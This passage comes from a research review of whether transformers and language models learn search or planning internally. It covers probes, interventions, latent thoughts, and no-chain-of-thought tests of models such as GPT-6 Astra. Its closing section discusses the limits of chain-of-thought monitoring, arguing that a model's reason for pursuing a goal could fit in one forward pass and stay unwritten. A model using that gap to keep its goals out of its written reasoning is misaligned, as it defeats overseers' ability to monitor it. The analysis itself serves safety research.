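| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| From other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

Always answering zero would score about 15%. Measured against that baseline, transformers trained on traces from other problems solved most short problems but almost no long ones. They could probably do short calculations internally but needed to write down intermediate results and use them later for long ones. In mazes, the answer is itself a list of steps, so a transformer can use the path it has written so far even when the trace is worthless. This may be why traces from other problems did less harm there.

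With 10% shuffling, accuracy hardly changed, even though none of the traces passed the automatic check. Among the transformers trained on correct traces, 31.6% of the right answers to the hardest problems came with an invalid trace.

Higher accuracy after training on search traces is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the search it writes. Lehnert and colleagues' transformers wrote out the steps of A* correctly, but their solutions might not depend on those steps. A direct test would be to change one step of the trace before the transformer writes the solution and see whether the solution changes accordingly.

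### Taking the written steps away

A network that has learned to write its steps can sometimes learn to leave some or all of them unwritten. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) reports that a model trained on shortened search traces for Countdown did part of the work internally without losing performance. Xu and colleagues had some success removing the written steps altogether on small star graphs.

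Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, studied the same method on tasks without search, mainly counters. A counter adds each input to its current state and keeps the remainder after division by n:

new state = (old state + input) mod n.

With n = 7 and a starting state of 0, the inputs 3, 5 and 6 produce the states 3, 1 and 0. Every state has only one possible successor, so the task involves no choices.

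Transformers trained only on the final state failed to learn the task, while those that wrote every state succeeded. A third group began by writing every state, and the researchers then removed the states from the training text one by one, starting with the first. These transformers often learned to give the final state immediately, and some did so with a single layer. Each run either solved the task or stayed near chance, so the researchers measured the share of 30 seeds that exceeded 95% accuracy.

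They expected that a network might need a layer for each step it no longer wrote. To test this, they compared transformers with 4, 10 and 25 layers on sequences of 25 inputs, keeping the number of parameters about the same. Extra width helped more than extra depth, and the 25-layer transformers did poorly.

So few layers are enough for this task because the network can add up all the inputs at once and take the remainder at the end. For example, 3 + 5 + 6 = 14, which leaves 0 when divided by 7. Path-finding has no such total, and each lookup depends on the result of an earlier one. The advantage of width may therefore not carry over to search, and Saparov and colleagues found no clear benefit from width when the networks had to name the next node directly.

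The transformers that stopped writing their steps also generalised less well: when the researchers changed the input distribution to produce unusual totals, far fewer of these runs succeeded than runs that still wrote every state. With n = 7 and 25 random inputs, the total averages 75 and is usually between 55 and 95, but it can be anything from 0 to 150. A network that has learned the right remainders only for common totals will fail on the others. Tsilivis and colleagues similarly suspect that it's hard to learn a remainder over many inputs at once from ordinary random sequences.

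Success also depended on n. Counters with n = 11 or 13 were harder to learn this way than those with 14, 15 or 16. The researchers suggest this is because 11 and 13 are prime. A network can work out a remainder for 14 by combining the simpler remainders for 2 and 7, but a prime can't be split like this.

Removing the written states gradually wasn't always necessary. A random mixture of examples with different numbers of written states also worked, as long as each example indicated how long the answer should be. The researchers also prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn to tell whether a hidden set of bits contains an odd number of ones by first writing partial results and then dropping them. Learning this directly is believed to be computationally hard. Both results fit the explanation given for star graphs, that easier versions of a problem help training find a procedure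 the network could already carry out.

### Repeating layers on puzzles with several solutions

A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, much like the recurrent networks that solve mazes. *Best-of-Depth* (Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) tested this design on two puzzles. In the first, a 10×10 chessboard already holds five queens, and the network must add five more so that no two queens attack each other. In the second, it must colour a ten-node graph with three colours so that connected nodes have different colours. The network proposes a complete solution after every loop.

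Each puzzle in the test has several solutions, which causes a problem for ordinary training. If the examples show different solutions to the same puzzle, a network that predicts each square separately can end up blending them into an invalid board. Best-of-Depth compares the target with the output after every loop and trains only on the closest match:

loss = min(L₁, L₂, …, L_D),

where L_d is the error after loop d and D is the number of loops in training. Different loops can then specialise in different solutions.

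The researchers trained with 16 loops of two layers. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles for which at least one proposal was valid:

| Network | Proposals counted | Queens | Colouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 separate layers | 1 | 9.8 | 39.6 |
| 32 separate layers | 1 | 10.9 | 44.5 |
| 16 loops, trained on the last output | 16 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| 64 loops, trained on the last output | 64 | 81.1 | 74.1 |
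| 16 loops, Best-of-Depth | 16 | 97.1 | 99.7 |
| 64 loops, Best-of-Depth | 64 | 99.0 | 99.9 |

Running two layers 16 times applies as many layers in sequence as the 32-layer network does, so the looped network's advantage doesn't come from extra depth alone. The looped network also gets up to 16 attempts instead of one, but on the queens puzzle, the version trained on its last output made no valid proposals in the first eight loops, so early guesses can't explain its lead.

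With Best-of-Depth, the network also found more of the possible solutions. After 64 loops, it found 91.0% of them for the queens puzzle and 72.2% for colouring, compared with 45.8% and 18.6% for the network trained on its last output. In another experiment, the training examples included only one solution for each graph. The network still found 29.4% of the other solutions to those graphs, so it had not just memorised the ones it had seen.

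This resembles search because the network moves from one complete proposed solution to another, but a separate program decides which are valid. The researchers tracked how the internal state moved between solutions and did not test whether the network checks its own proposals against the task's rules. The network could be repairing conflicts by applying local rules, just as a network can solve a maze by filling in dead ends.

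Extra loops at test time also couldn't make up for too few in training. On the queens puzzle, networks trained with 4, 8 and 16 loops solved 16.1%, 94.8% and 99.0% of the test puzzles when run for 64 loops. With the same 64 loops of computation, the network trained with 16 found more of the puzzle's solutions in four runs of 16 loops from slightly different starting states (94.1%) than in one long run (88.3%).

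## What each test for search can and cannot show

The looped transformers that solved the queens puzzle did better with extra loops, but they might have been using local rules to repair conflicts rather than searching. All five kinds of evidence have a similar weakness, because a network can pass the test without searching or fail it despite searching.

| Test | How a network without search can pass | How a network with search can fail | Control |
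|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution test | Its heuristic still holds on the new problems | Its search has a limited range or relies on estimates that don't carry over | Problems on which the heuristic and search give different answers |
| Extra computation | It applies a rule in rounds, and each round improves the answer | Its search has already finished, or errors build up | Run the suspected rule for the same number of rounds and compare |
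| Probe | The information comes from the input or the probe, or the network never uses it | It stores the information in a form the probe can't read | Probes on the raw input, on an untrained network and on arbitrary labels |
| Causal intervention | The change pushes activations outside their normal range | Another part of the network takes over | Activations from real inputs; random changes of the same size |
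| Reconstruction | The method is flexible enough to fit almost any algorithm | It uses an algorithm nobody looked for | An untrained network, rival algorithms and new problems |

### New problems

Dead-end filling works on loop-free mazes of any size, so testing a network on larger loop-free mazes can't reveal whether it uses this method. Testing it on mazes with loops can, just as testing on matched pairs of graphs can reveal whether a network relies on counting edges.

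Failure is harder to interpret, because a system that searches can still fail. MuZero has a built-in tree search over its own predictions, yet it did badly on new video-game levels when trained on only a few. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether more search or better predictions would help. They trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of the game Minipacman and tested it on new ones. Searching more positions per move raised its score only slightly, and beyond 125 positions the score dropped sharply. Search helped more when a perfect simulator replaced MuZero's own predictions, but the score levelled off far below what direct training on the test mazes would achieve.

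Even with a perfect simulator, a search can fail on new mazes if its learned estimates of which moves are promising and how good each position is don't carry over. It then examines the wrong moves and misjudges the results. A network that has learned to search could fail for the same reason. It could also be unable to look far enough ahead, like the path-merging network that failed beyond 14 steps, or have trouble reading a longer input. Researchers could separate these last two causes by varying the lookahead while keeping the number of edges fixed, then varying the number of edges while keeping the lookahead fixed.

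### Extra computation

Many procedures improve with repetition without ever comparing plans. An old method for finding the square root of 2 starts from a guess x and repeats

x_new = (x + 2/x) / 2.

Starting from 1, Newton's method for finding the square root of 2 gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Each round improves the answer, but the method never generates alternatives or chooses between them. A network can refine a map of reachable squares in a similar way. To test for this, researchers can run the suspected update rule themselves and check whether its answers match the network's after each round.

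Extra computation can help even a network that relies on surface cues, as it helped the pause-token transformer that Cheng and Zhang trained. That transformer lost accuracy on longer paths when it was given seven filler tokens instead of the usual six.

A lack of improvement doesn't rule out search either. Hamrick and colleagues let MuZero examine up to 625 positions per move in several games and control tasks, and its median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with its usual, smaller search. Sokoban was one of the few tasks where more search helped slightly. When they replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator. Breadth-first search tries moves that the trained agent would rarely make, and the agent's estimates for the resulting positions were poor.

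MuZero needed search much more in training than in testing. An agent that searched during training but not in the test reached 90.3% of full MuZero's performance, while one that barely searched at all reached 46.7%. So searching during training can help an agent play well later without searching.

### Information that is present but unused

Besides probing the raw input, researchers probe an untrained copy of the network, because even random weights can mix the input in useful ways. Neither comparison rules out that the probe has learned to work out the answer itself. A control task tests for this by training the same kind of probe on labels unrelated to the network's task. In a graph problem, the researcher could permanently assign each node name a random "yes" or "no". Suppose one probe predicts whether a node can reach the goal with 90% accuracy, and another of the same kind predicts the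 random labels with 88% accuracy. This kind of probe can then learn almost any labels, so the 90% is little evidence about the network. It would be much better evidence if accuracy on the random labels were only 55%.

A linear probe can have low accuracy even when the network has the information. The network may store it in a form that the probe can't read, or spread it over several layers, as the ResNet that played Sokoban seemed to do.

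None of these controls shows that the network uses what the probe finds. Two studies tested this for Coconut, a training method that gradually replaces written reasoning steps with latent thoughts, which are internal states that the network feeds back to itself as input. Coconut's developers had reported that these thoughts resembled breadth-first search on a path-finding task. The first thoughts seemed to hold several candidate nodes, and later ones gave increasing weight to nodes that led to the target.

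Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, compared Coconut with a network that had the same curriculum but received learned filler tokens instead of its own states. This network showed the same search-like pattern without any feedback. Another network kept the feedback but trained on the curriculum's stages partly out of order, and it showed the opposite pattern. The pattern therefore isn't specific to the feedback that was supposed to produce it. The researchers then removed the thoughts at test time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

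| Network | Path-finding | Path-finding, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, stages partly out of order | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| Filler tokens instead of feedback | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Coconut did just as well on path-finding without the states that looked like a search, but it depended heavily on them in arithmetic. A result on one task therefore doesn't show whether a method produces useful latent thoughts in general.

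Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found that a model's reliance on its thoughts also depends on whether it was pretrained or trained from scratch. They fine-tuned four pretrained language models with Coconut, and removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. In the pretrained GPT-2 model that they probed, the final answer dominated from the start, so the model had apparently found it in one forward pass and then copied it along. Small transformers trained from scratch on a simpler version of the task did need their thoughts. Without them, a two-layer transformer's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%.

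This fits the results of Cheng and Zhang, whose networks also started from random weights and often changed their answers when the researchers swapped internal states. So the two disputing papers don't refute their finding, but they show that a search-like pattern alone would not have established it. Training from scratch doesn't always make a network rely on its thoughts, though. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues made the transformer deeper and narrower, with about the same number of parameters, a 12-layer version scored 72.4% with its thoughts and 70.0% without them.

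*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) claims that its method makes latent reasoning follow several chains at once on maths problems. It supports this by measuring how many reasoning paths the latent states show evidence of. Such a measure can show that several paths are present, but not that the answer depends on more than one of them.

### Interventions outside the normal range

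Removing a component can understate its role, because another part of the network may take over. Aswal and colleagues found a sign of this in Coconut's path-finding. Removing the directions in the thoughts that the answer was most sensitive to had no effect, but strongly amplifying them changed the answers far more often than amplifying random directions. The researchers conclude that a network's use of its thoughts is a matter of degree.

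Strong amplification has the opposite risk, because it can produce activations that never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show what can go wrong with a tiny network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. One layer has four activations, h₁ to h₄, and feeds three units. The network answers A if any of the three is active. The third unit computes

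u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

Inputs of class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). In all four cases u₃ is zero, and the other two units detect A.

To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), so u₃ rises to 0.5 and the answer changes to A, while the two units that normally recognise A stay off. The intervention worked through u₃, which no natural input activates, but the researcher would think it had revealed how the network recognises A.

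Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods push activations outside their natural range, although this doesn't always invalidate the conclusions. They recommend reporting how far the activations move and repeating the intervention in different contexts, since a change that seems harmless in one can alter the answer in another. Random changes of the same size, as in the Sokoban experiments, help show whether any large disturbance would have the same effect.

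Swapping in a whole state from a matched problem is safer than swapping in part of one, because the whole state occurs naturally, though perhaps not together with the rest of the activations. For example, if the natural states fill a circle of radius r, combining the horizontal position of one with the vertical position of another can give a point outside the circle, as far as r√2 from the centre.

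### Finding the algorithm one looked for

To reconstruct an algorithm, researchers must match its variables to the network's activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can match any network perfectly if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. In its experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights. When the mapping is allowed to be complicated enough, it does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Allowing only linear mappings reduces this risk, but it can miss variables that the network stores in a non-linear form.

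The path-merging analysis discarded operations that didn't fit, so researchers could look for rival algorithms in the same way and compare how many graphs each one explains. A better test is whether the proposed algorithm predicts the network's mistakes, as dead-end filling did for mazes with loops.

A reconstruction also needs testing on problems not used to find it. Cheng and Zhang tested their eight components this way and repeated the swaps of internal states on separate problems. With only the eight components active, swapping redirected the answer up to 63.9 percentage points more often than not swapping, compared with 69.9 points for the full network. With eight random components, swapping had almost no such effect. The selected components therefore preserve both the network's answers and its response to a swap.

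If no proposed algorithm fits, the network may be using an unfamiliar one or a mixture of several, so a failed reconstruction is weak evidence against search.

### Chance between training runs

Even a perfect test of one network can't show that a training condition produces search, because another seed might give a different result. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured variation between seeds in the Pythia language models, using ten seeds for each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. One task was to complete a sequence when it appeared in the text a second time. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

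The ability to copy a sequence appeared suddenly, at the same time as certain attention patterns. When the researchers inserted these patterns into a version of the network saved just before then, it gained most of the ability. Chance may matter in the same way for path-finding, which also requires attention to find the right item in a long list, although copying a sequence isn't itself search.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition with hundreds of random seeds, then tested them on numbers longer than those in training. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. Successful runs first appeared abruptly, at three layers in one experiment, but their share then grew gradually with size. An experimenter who trained only one seed per size could see either a smooth trend or a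 sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

Results from only a few seeds can be misleading. Suppose a small and a large network both learn to search in 50% of runs. With one seed each, the chance that only the large one succeeds is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, and size will then seem to matter. If size does matter, and the success rates are 30% for the small network and 70% for the large one, the chance that the large one succeeds and the small one fails is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so the experiment misses the trend 51% of the time.

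| Seeds per size | No real trend, but the large network's success rate looks at least two-thirds higher (in absolute terms) | Real trend, but the large network doesn't come out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 51% |
| 3 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5% |

Ten seeds are enough to detect a difference this large, but they can't establish that a network never learns to search. If training succeeds a quarter of the time, there is still about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) that all ten runs fail. Likewise, ten successes don't guarantee that the next run will succeed.

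The random seed can also affect the results of interventions. The two-layer transformer that scored 13.8% without its latent thoughts was a single result. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained three transformers of the same size, accuracy without latent thoughts averaged 30.9%, with a standard deviation of 8.4 points. For a four-layer design, the standard deviation was 20.8 points. The two-layer transformers clearly depended on their latent thoughts in both experiments, but a single run gives a poor estimate of how much.

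Studies of search should therefore report the share of seeds that succeed separately from how well the successful networks perform. The number of seeds matters too. Saparov and colleagues used 14 seeds per size to find that larger graphs make search harder to learn, but only four to find that larger networks don't help, so the first finding is better supported.

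## Whether the results carry over to large language models

Researchers can train a small network with many seeds, but they usually have only one finished version of a large language model and can't rerun its training with one condition changed. They can still compare models of different sizes from the same family, look for plans in the activations, and test how many steps a model completes before it writes anything.

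### Planning for a word that comes later

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for latent planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Their definition is causal. The model must contain a representation of a word or idea that it will produce later, and this representation must have two effects:

- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to produce the word, at some point after the next token.
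- **Backward planning:** it causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

A probe can't establish either effect. If a model is continuing the series 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict many future tokens even though the model doesn't need a plan. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin may already be active at "Texas" and cause the model to write "Austin" later. This is forward planning only, because the model would have written "is" anyway.

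In the main test, the model continues sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", so the article depends on a noun the model hasn't written yet. All five models chose "a" in over 80% of cases that required it. Only the 14-billion-parameter model did equally well with "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a", which is much more common in English, and the other two were in between.

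A similar test used sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". The smaller models could work out the number but failed to use it one word earlier to choose the verb, producing errors like "there are 1 dog".

To find the mechanism, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express each feed-forward block's computation as a large set of features, few of them active at once. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they strengthened other features that promote "an". When the researchers set the "accountant" features to zero, the model became less likely to write "an". When they multiplied such features by five in cases where a model had failed, "an" became much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features didn't help. The effect was much weaker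 when they froze all the other features, so it depends on intermediate steps, not just on a direct association between "accountant" and "an".

This is good evidence that a word the model is about to write can affect the word before it, and that this happens more reliably in larger models. It isn't evidence of search, because the model can retrieve "accountant" from the description in one step, without having to compare it with an alternative. The trend with size also isn't evidence about whether larger models look further ahead, since the noun always comes just after the article.

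### Rhyming couplets

Poetry requires a longer plan. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. As Hanna and Ameisen describe the work, the model received a first line about a carrot that ended in "grab it" and wrote a second line that ended in "starving rabbit". A "rabbit" feature controlled the last word and shaped the words leading up to it. When the researchers altered such features, both the rhyme and the earlier part of the line changed, which meets both conditions of the definition.

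Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen-3 models on 985 first lines. The largest of the five found a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, but it seemed to do little planning. The rhyme had little influence on how it began the second line. Near the end of that line, certain features made it attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match.

The researchers then suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, so there was some forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers took the second lines written with and without this intervention and removed the last word from each. They steered the model towards the new rhyme again and let it finish both lines. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both, so the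 wording of the altered line hadn't made the new rhyme any more likely than the original wording had.

The models did have features for a specific upcoming word on some couplets, though rarely. Hanna and Ameisen used these features to steer the models as they continued 100 simple children's stories. The models often produced the chosen word, and the larger ones sometimes built a suitable phrase around it, such as "in the night". But few outputs contained the word, adapted the context to it and still made sense, and the results depended on how strongly the researchers steered.

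Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Qwen models differ in training as well as size, so the contrast between them can't be attributed to scale. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn planning piecemeal, wherever it reduces training error enough to justify the capacity it uses. They also point to teacher forcing, the training method behind the shortcut in star graphs. If a model fails to predict "an" during training, it still receives the correct article and can then predict "accountant" without having planned for it. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own mistakes, so it may create more pressure to plan, but their study doesn't test this.

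### Planning within a chain of thought

When a model writes out its reasoning, it produces hundreds or thousands of tokens before the answer, and a plan could in principle exist from the start. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the remaining text a probe could predict from the activations at each token. They used 12 sets of problems and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained on these problems by reinforcement learning.

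For the smaller model, the probe's five best guesses included the right token more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy then generally declined up to the eighth token, the furthest tested. It fell less on tasks where the written steps follow a fixed pattern, such as counting digits. Qwen3-32B's text was much harder to predict. Part of the decline at later tokens would occur even in a model with a clear plan, because the model picks its words partly at random and can express the same step in many ways.

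The final answer is a better target, since it doesn't depend on wording. In one task, the model has to determine whether a digit appears an even or an odd number of times in a list. The table shows the probability that the probe gave to the right answer after each of the last digits the model counted, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Model | Third from last | Second from last | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
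| 7-billion-parameter model trained on the tasks | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

The prompt contained the whole list from the start, but the probe found no sign that either model had counted even one digit ahead of the text it had written.

Another task resembles the path-finding problems given to small transformers. The model receives a list of edges that form either one large cycle or two smaller ones, and must determine whether two nodes are connected. The answer became readable only after the model wrote out a complete path or cycle. Without written reasoning, the models did little better than guessing on both tasks.

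On questions that mainly test knowledge, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens. But on almost all tasks, these early predictions were less accurate than the model's answers when it had to respond immediately. Xu, Yu and colleagues therefore interpret the early predictions as a rough first impression rather than the result of a plan.

The probes may have missed something, and the researchers didn't intervene on the activations. The models could also write out their reasoning, so they had little need to work out the answer early. The study is better evidence of what models do when they can write than of the limits of what they can do internally.

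### Multi-step problems without written reasoning

Tests that rule out written reasoning measure that limit more directly. In January 2023, Leo Gao hypothesised that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. One of his test questions asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro the question 128 times each, and both answered correctly every time. But the question requires only two sequential steps, because a model can look up both numbers in parallel and then add them. The question has also been public for years, so it may appear in training data.

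A test from September 2026 went much further. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports how OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra did on 37 sets of problems when it had to answer immediately. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens. The table gives some of the results:

| Task | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-1, puzzles about inferring a rule from coloured grids | 92 |
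| Chess puzzles | 78 |
| Tower of London, a puzzle about rearranging balls on pegs | 70 |
| ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid puzzles | 55 |
| Sudoku | 31 |
| KenKen, a number puzzle with arithmetic constraints | 15 |

In a chain of lookups, each result determines the next lookup, so there is nothing to choose between. Sudoku and KenKen usually require long chains of deduction or trying out alternatives. Astra's scores suggest that it is much better at following a long chain than at searching. But the puzzles also differ from the lookups in length and format, which might also explain the gap, and the chess score doesn't quite fit either explanation. In chess, Astra could be looking ahead, as Leela's policy network does, or recognising common patterns, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

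The post also estimates Astra's time horizon without written reasoning, which is the time a person would need for problems that the model solves half the time. Redwood Research had earlier adapted this measure from tests of longer tasks, using a language model's estimates of how long people take. The short-answer tasks alone gave Astra a horizon of 2.5 hours, but this figure was extremely uncertain because Astra solved nearly everything in ten of the benchmarks. The estimate fell to 19 minutes when the testers added ten hypothetical benchmarks with problems that take people 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would solve none of them.

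The estimate depends heavily on results that nobody has measured. It also can't be converted into a number of search steps, because a problem may take a person a long time for reasons unrelated to depth, such as reading or recalling facts.

Astra also gained from extra tokens with no useful content. Adding the numbers 1 to 500 to the prompt raised its accuracy on competition maths by about 12 percentage points. The model writes nothing between reading this filler and giving its answer. Each token passes through the same layers, so filler allows more calculations in parallel but not a longer chain of dependent steps. Some of Astra's ability to answer immediately may therefore come from parallel computation.

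Astra's results can't be credited to scale alone. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …* that part of the model is a looped transformer, and loops allow more dependent steps in one forward pass without adding layers with new weights. OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited the looping so that the model's reasoning remains legible. OpenAI has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical model without loops.

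### The case for extrapolating from small networks

In both small and large transformers, each dependent step has to fit somewhere in a fixed sequence of layers, and training has to find weights that carry it out. Xu and colleagues, who ran the star-graph experiments, argue that these graphs are especially informative because they remove every shortcut and because a deeper graph only requires repeating the same lookup once more. If training can't find the procedure for these graphs, it may also fail on tasks where each step is different.

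The language models learned in the same two stages as the small transformer, which suggests that they face the same obstacle in training.

Fine-tuning and prompting give similar limits. In the scores Xu and colleagues report, three Qwen models and GPT-4o reached depth three or four with examples in the prompt, and four or five after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning never added more than one step. If the same holds for GPT-5.4, which the researchers could only prompt, its limit after fine-tuning would be about seven or eight. These results cover only four models and one task, but they make it less likely that prompting hid a much greater ability.

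### The case against

Many of these experiments use tiny networks. Saparov and colleagues' main network had a hidden size of 16, so its results can't rule out abilities that appear only in networks thousands or millions of times larger. Language models also learn many tasks at once and may be able to reuse a lookup learned for one task in another, whereas a network trained only on star graphs has to learn everything from them.

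The symmetry of star graphs is also a problem, because it removes the partial clues that realistic tasks such as programming provide. These clues make deep search easier to learn but also less necessary, because a model can follow them instead. A model could therefore do much better on realistic tasks than star graphs suggest, without searching any deeper.

Pretraining may also act as a curriculum. Ordinary text contains problems that need one, two or more steps, somewhat like the mixture of depths that let small transformers look up to 20 steps ahead. GPT-4o's ability at depth four before any fine-tuning fits this explanation. But GPT-5.4 was also pretrained, and its performance still declined after a few steps. Any curriculum in its training data was evidently much less effective for this task than one designed for it.

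Hanna and Ameisen give another reason for caution about inferring either limits or abilities. If models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, depending on how common and important it is, then a limit on one task predicts little about another. Star graphs are rare in ordinary text, so a model's limit on them may be lower than on tasks it has practised often. Equally, good planning for grammar or chess wouldn't imply a general ability to plan.

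The effects of training conditions seem more likely to carry over to large models than the specific numbers measured. A mixture of easy and hard problems should help a large model for the same reason it helps a small one, but the experiments give no reason to think that five or seven steps is a general limit.

### How the forecasts have held up

Saparov and colleagues suggested that larger transformers would still not learn to search robustly under standard training. Results on star graphs partly support this. The deepest level that fine-tuned models could learn rose only from three to five as model size increased from under two million parameters to that of GPT-4o.

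That measure hides a lot of progress, though, because it counts a depth as solved or unsolved and ignores how well the model does there. Averaging the scores that Xu and colleagues report for different numbers of branches, with examples in the prompt, gives these levels of skill, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Depth | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
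| 5 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| 6 | −0.03 | 0.63 |

The newer model performs well at depth five, where the older model showed almost no skill. This improvement is much larger than a two-step increase in the maximum depth would suggest, but the newer model still isn't robust, since its performance declines with every further step. The two models differ in their training as well as their scale, so scale may not be the reason for the improvement.

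Xu and colleagues thought the limit was unlikely to vanish abruptly in the most capable models. Astra's perfect score on ten lookups is some evidence against this, but it doesn't directly refute it, because the benchmarks didn't include star graphs, where the model has to work out from a shuffled list which way each edge leads. A simple test would be to run the same star graphs on Astra without allowing written reasoning.

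Even if Astra passed, the forecast about scale might still be correct, because something other than scale might explain the result. Saparov and colleagues had proposed two remedies, a curriculum and a transformer that repeats its layers. Astra reportedly repeats its layers, and broad pretraining may provide something like a curriculum. Leo Gao's forecast has fared worse, since models answered his question reliably, but his forecast was about combining facts, not search.

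### Searching in writing

All these limits apply to what a model does in a single forward pass. Companies now train their leading models to reason in writing before they answer, so a model that can advance only a few steps internally can still carry out a long search by writing down a partial result, continuing from it, and backtracking when that fails.

The Qwen models succeeded at depth twenty on star graphs once they wrote down each node, which shows how much difference writing makes. Reasoning models can also write far more than that task requires. Qwen3-32B's chains of thought averaged over 7,000 tokens in Xu, Yu and colleagues' experiments, so even one useful step every hundred tokens would allow about 70 steps. The depth limit found on star graphs therefore doesn't limit how far a reasoning model can plan in total. The experiments on written search are a better guide to that, though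 they also showed that a network's answer doesn't always depend on the steps it has written.

The distinction matters for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of unwanted behaviour. Xu and colleagues conclude that if similar limits apply beyond planning on graphs, models will have to write out complex reasoning, which makes monitoring more reliable. They cite evidence that written reasoning tends to reflect the actual reasoning when a task can't be done without it. Elsewhere they call written reasoning a fundamental necessity for such tasks, but experiments on one family of graphs can't establish that.

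Even if the condition holds, the argument has another gap. A model might need to write out a long calculation but not its reason for doing it, since deciding to pursue a goal may take only a step or two and fit easily into a forward pass. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
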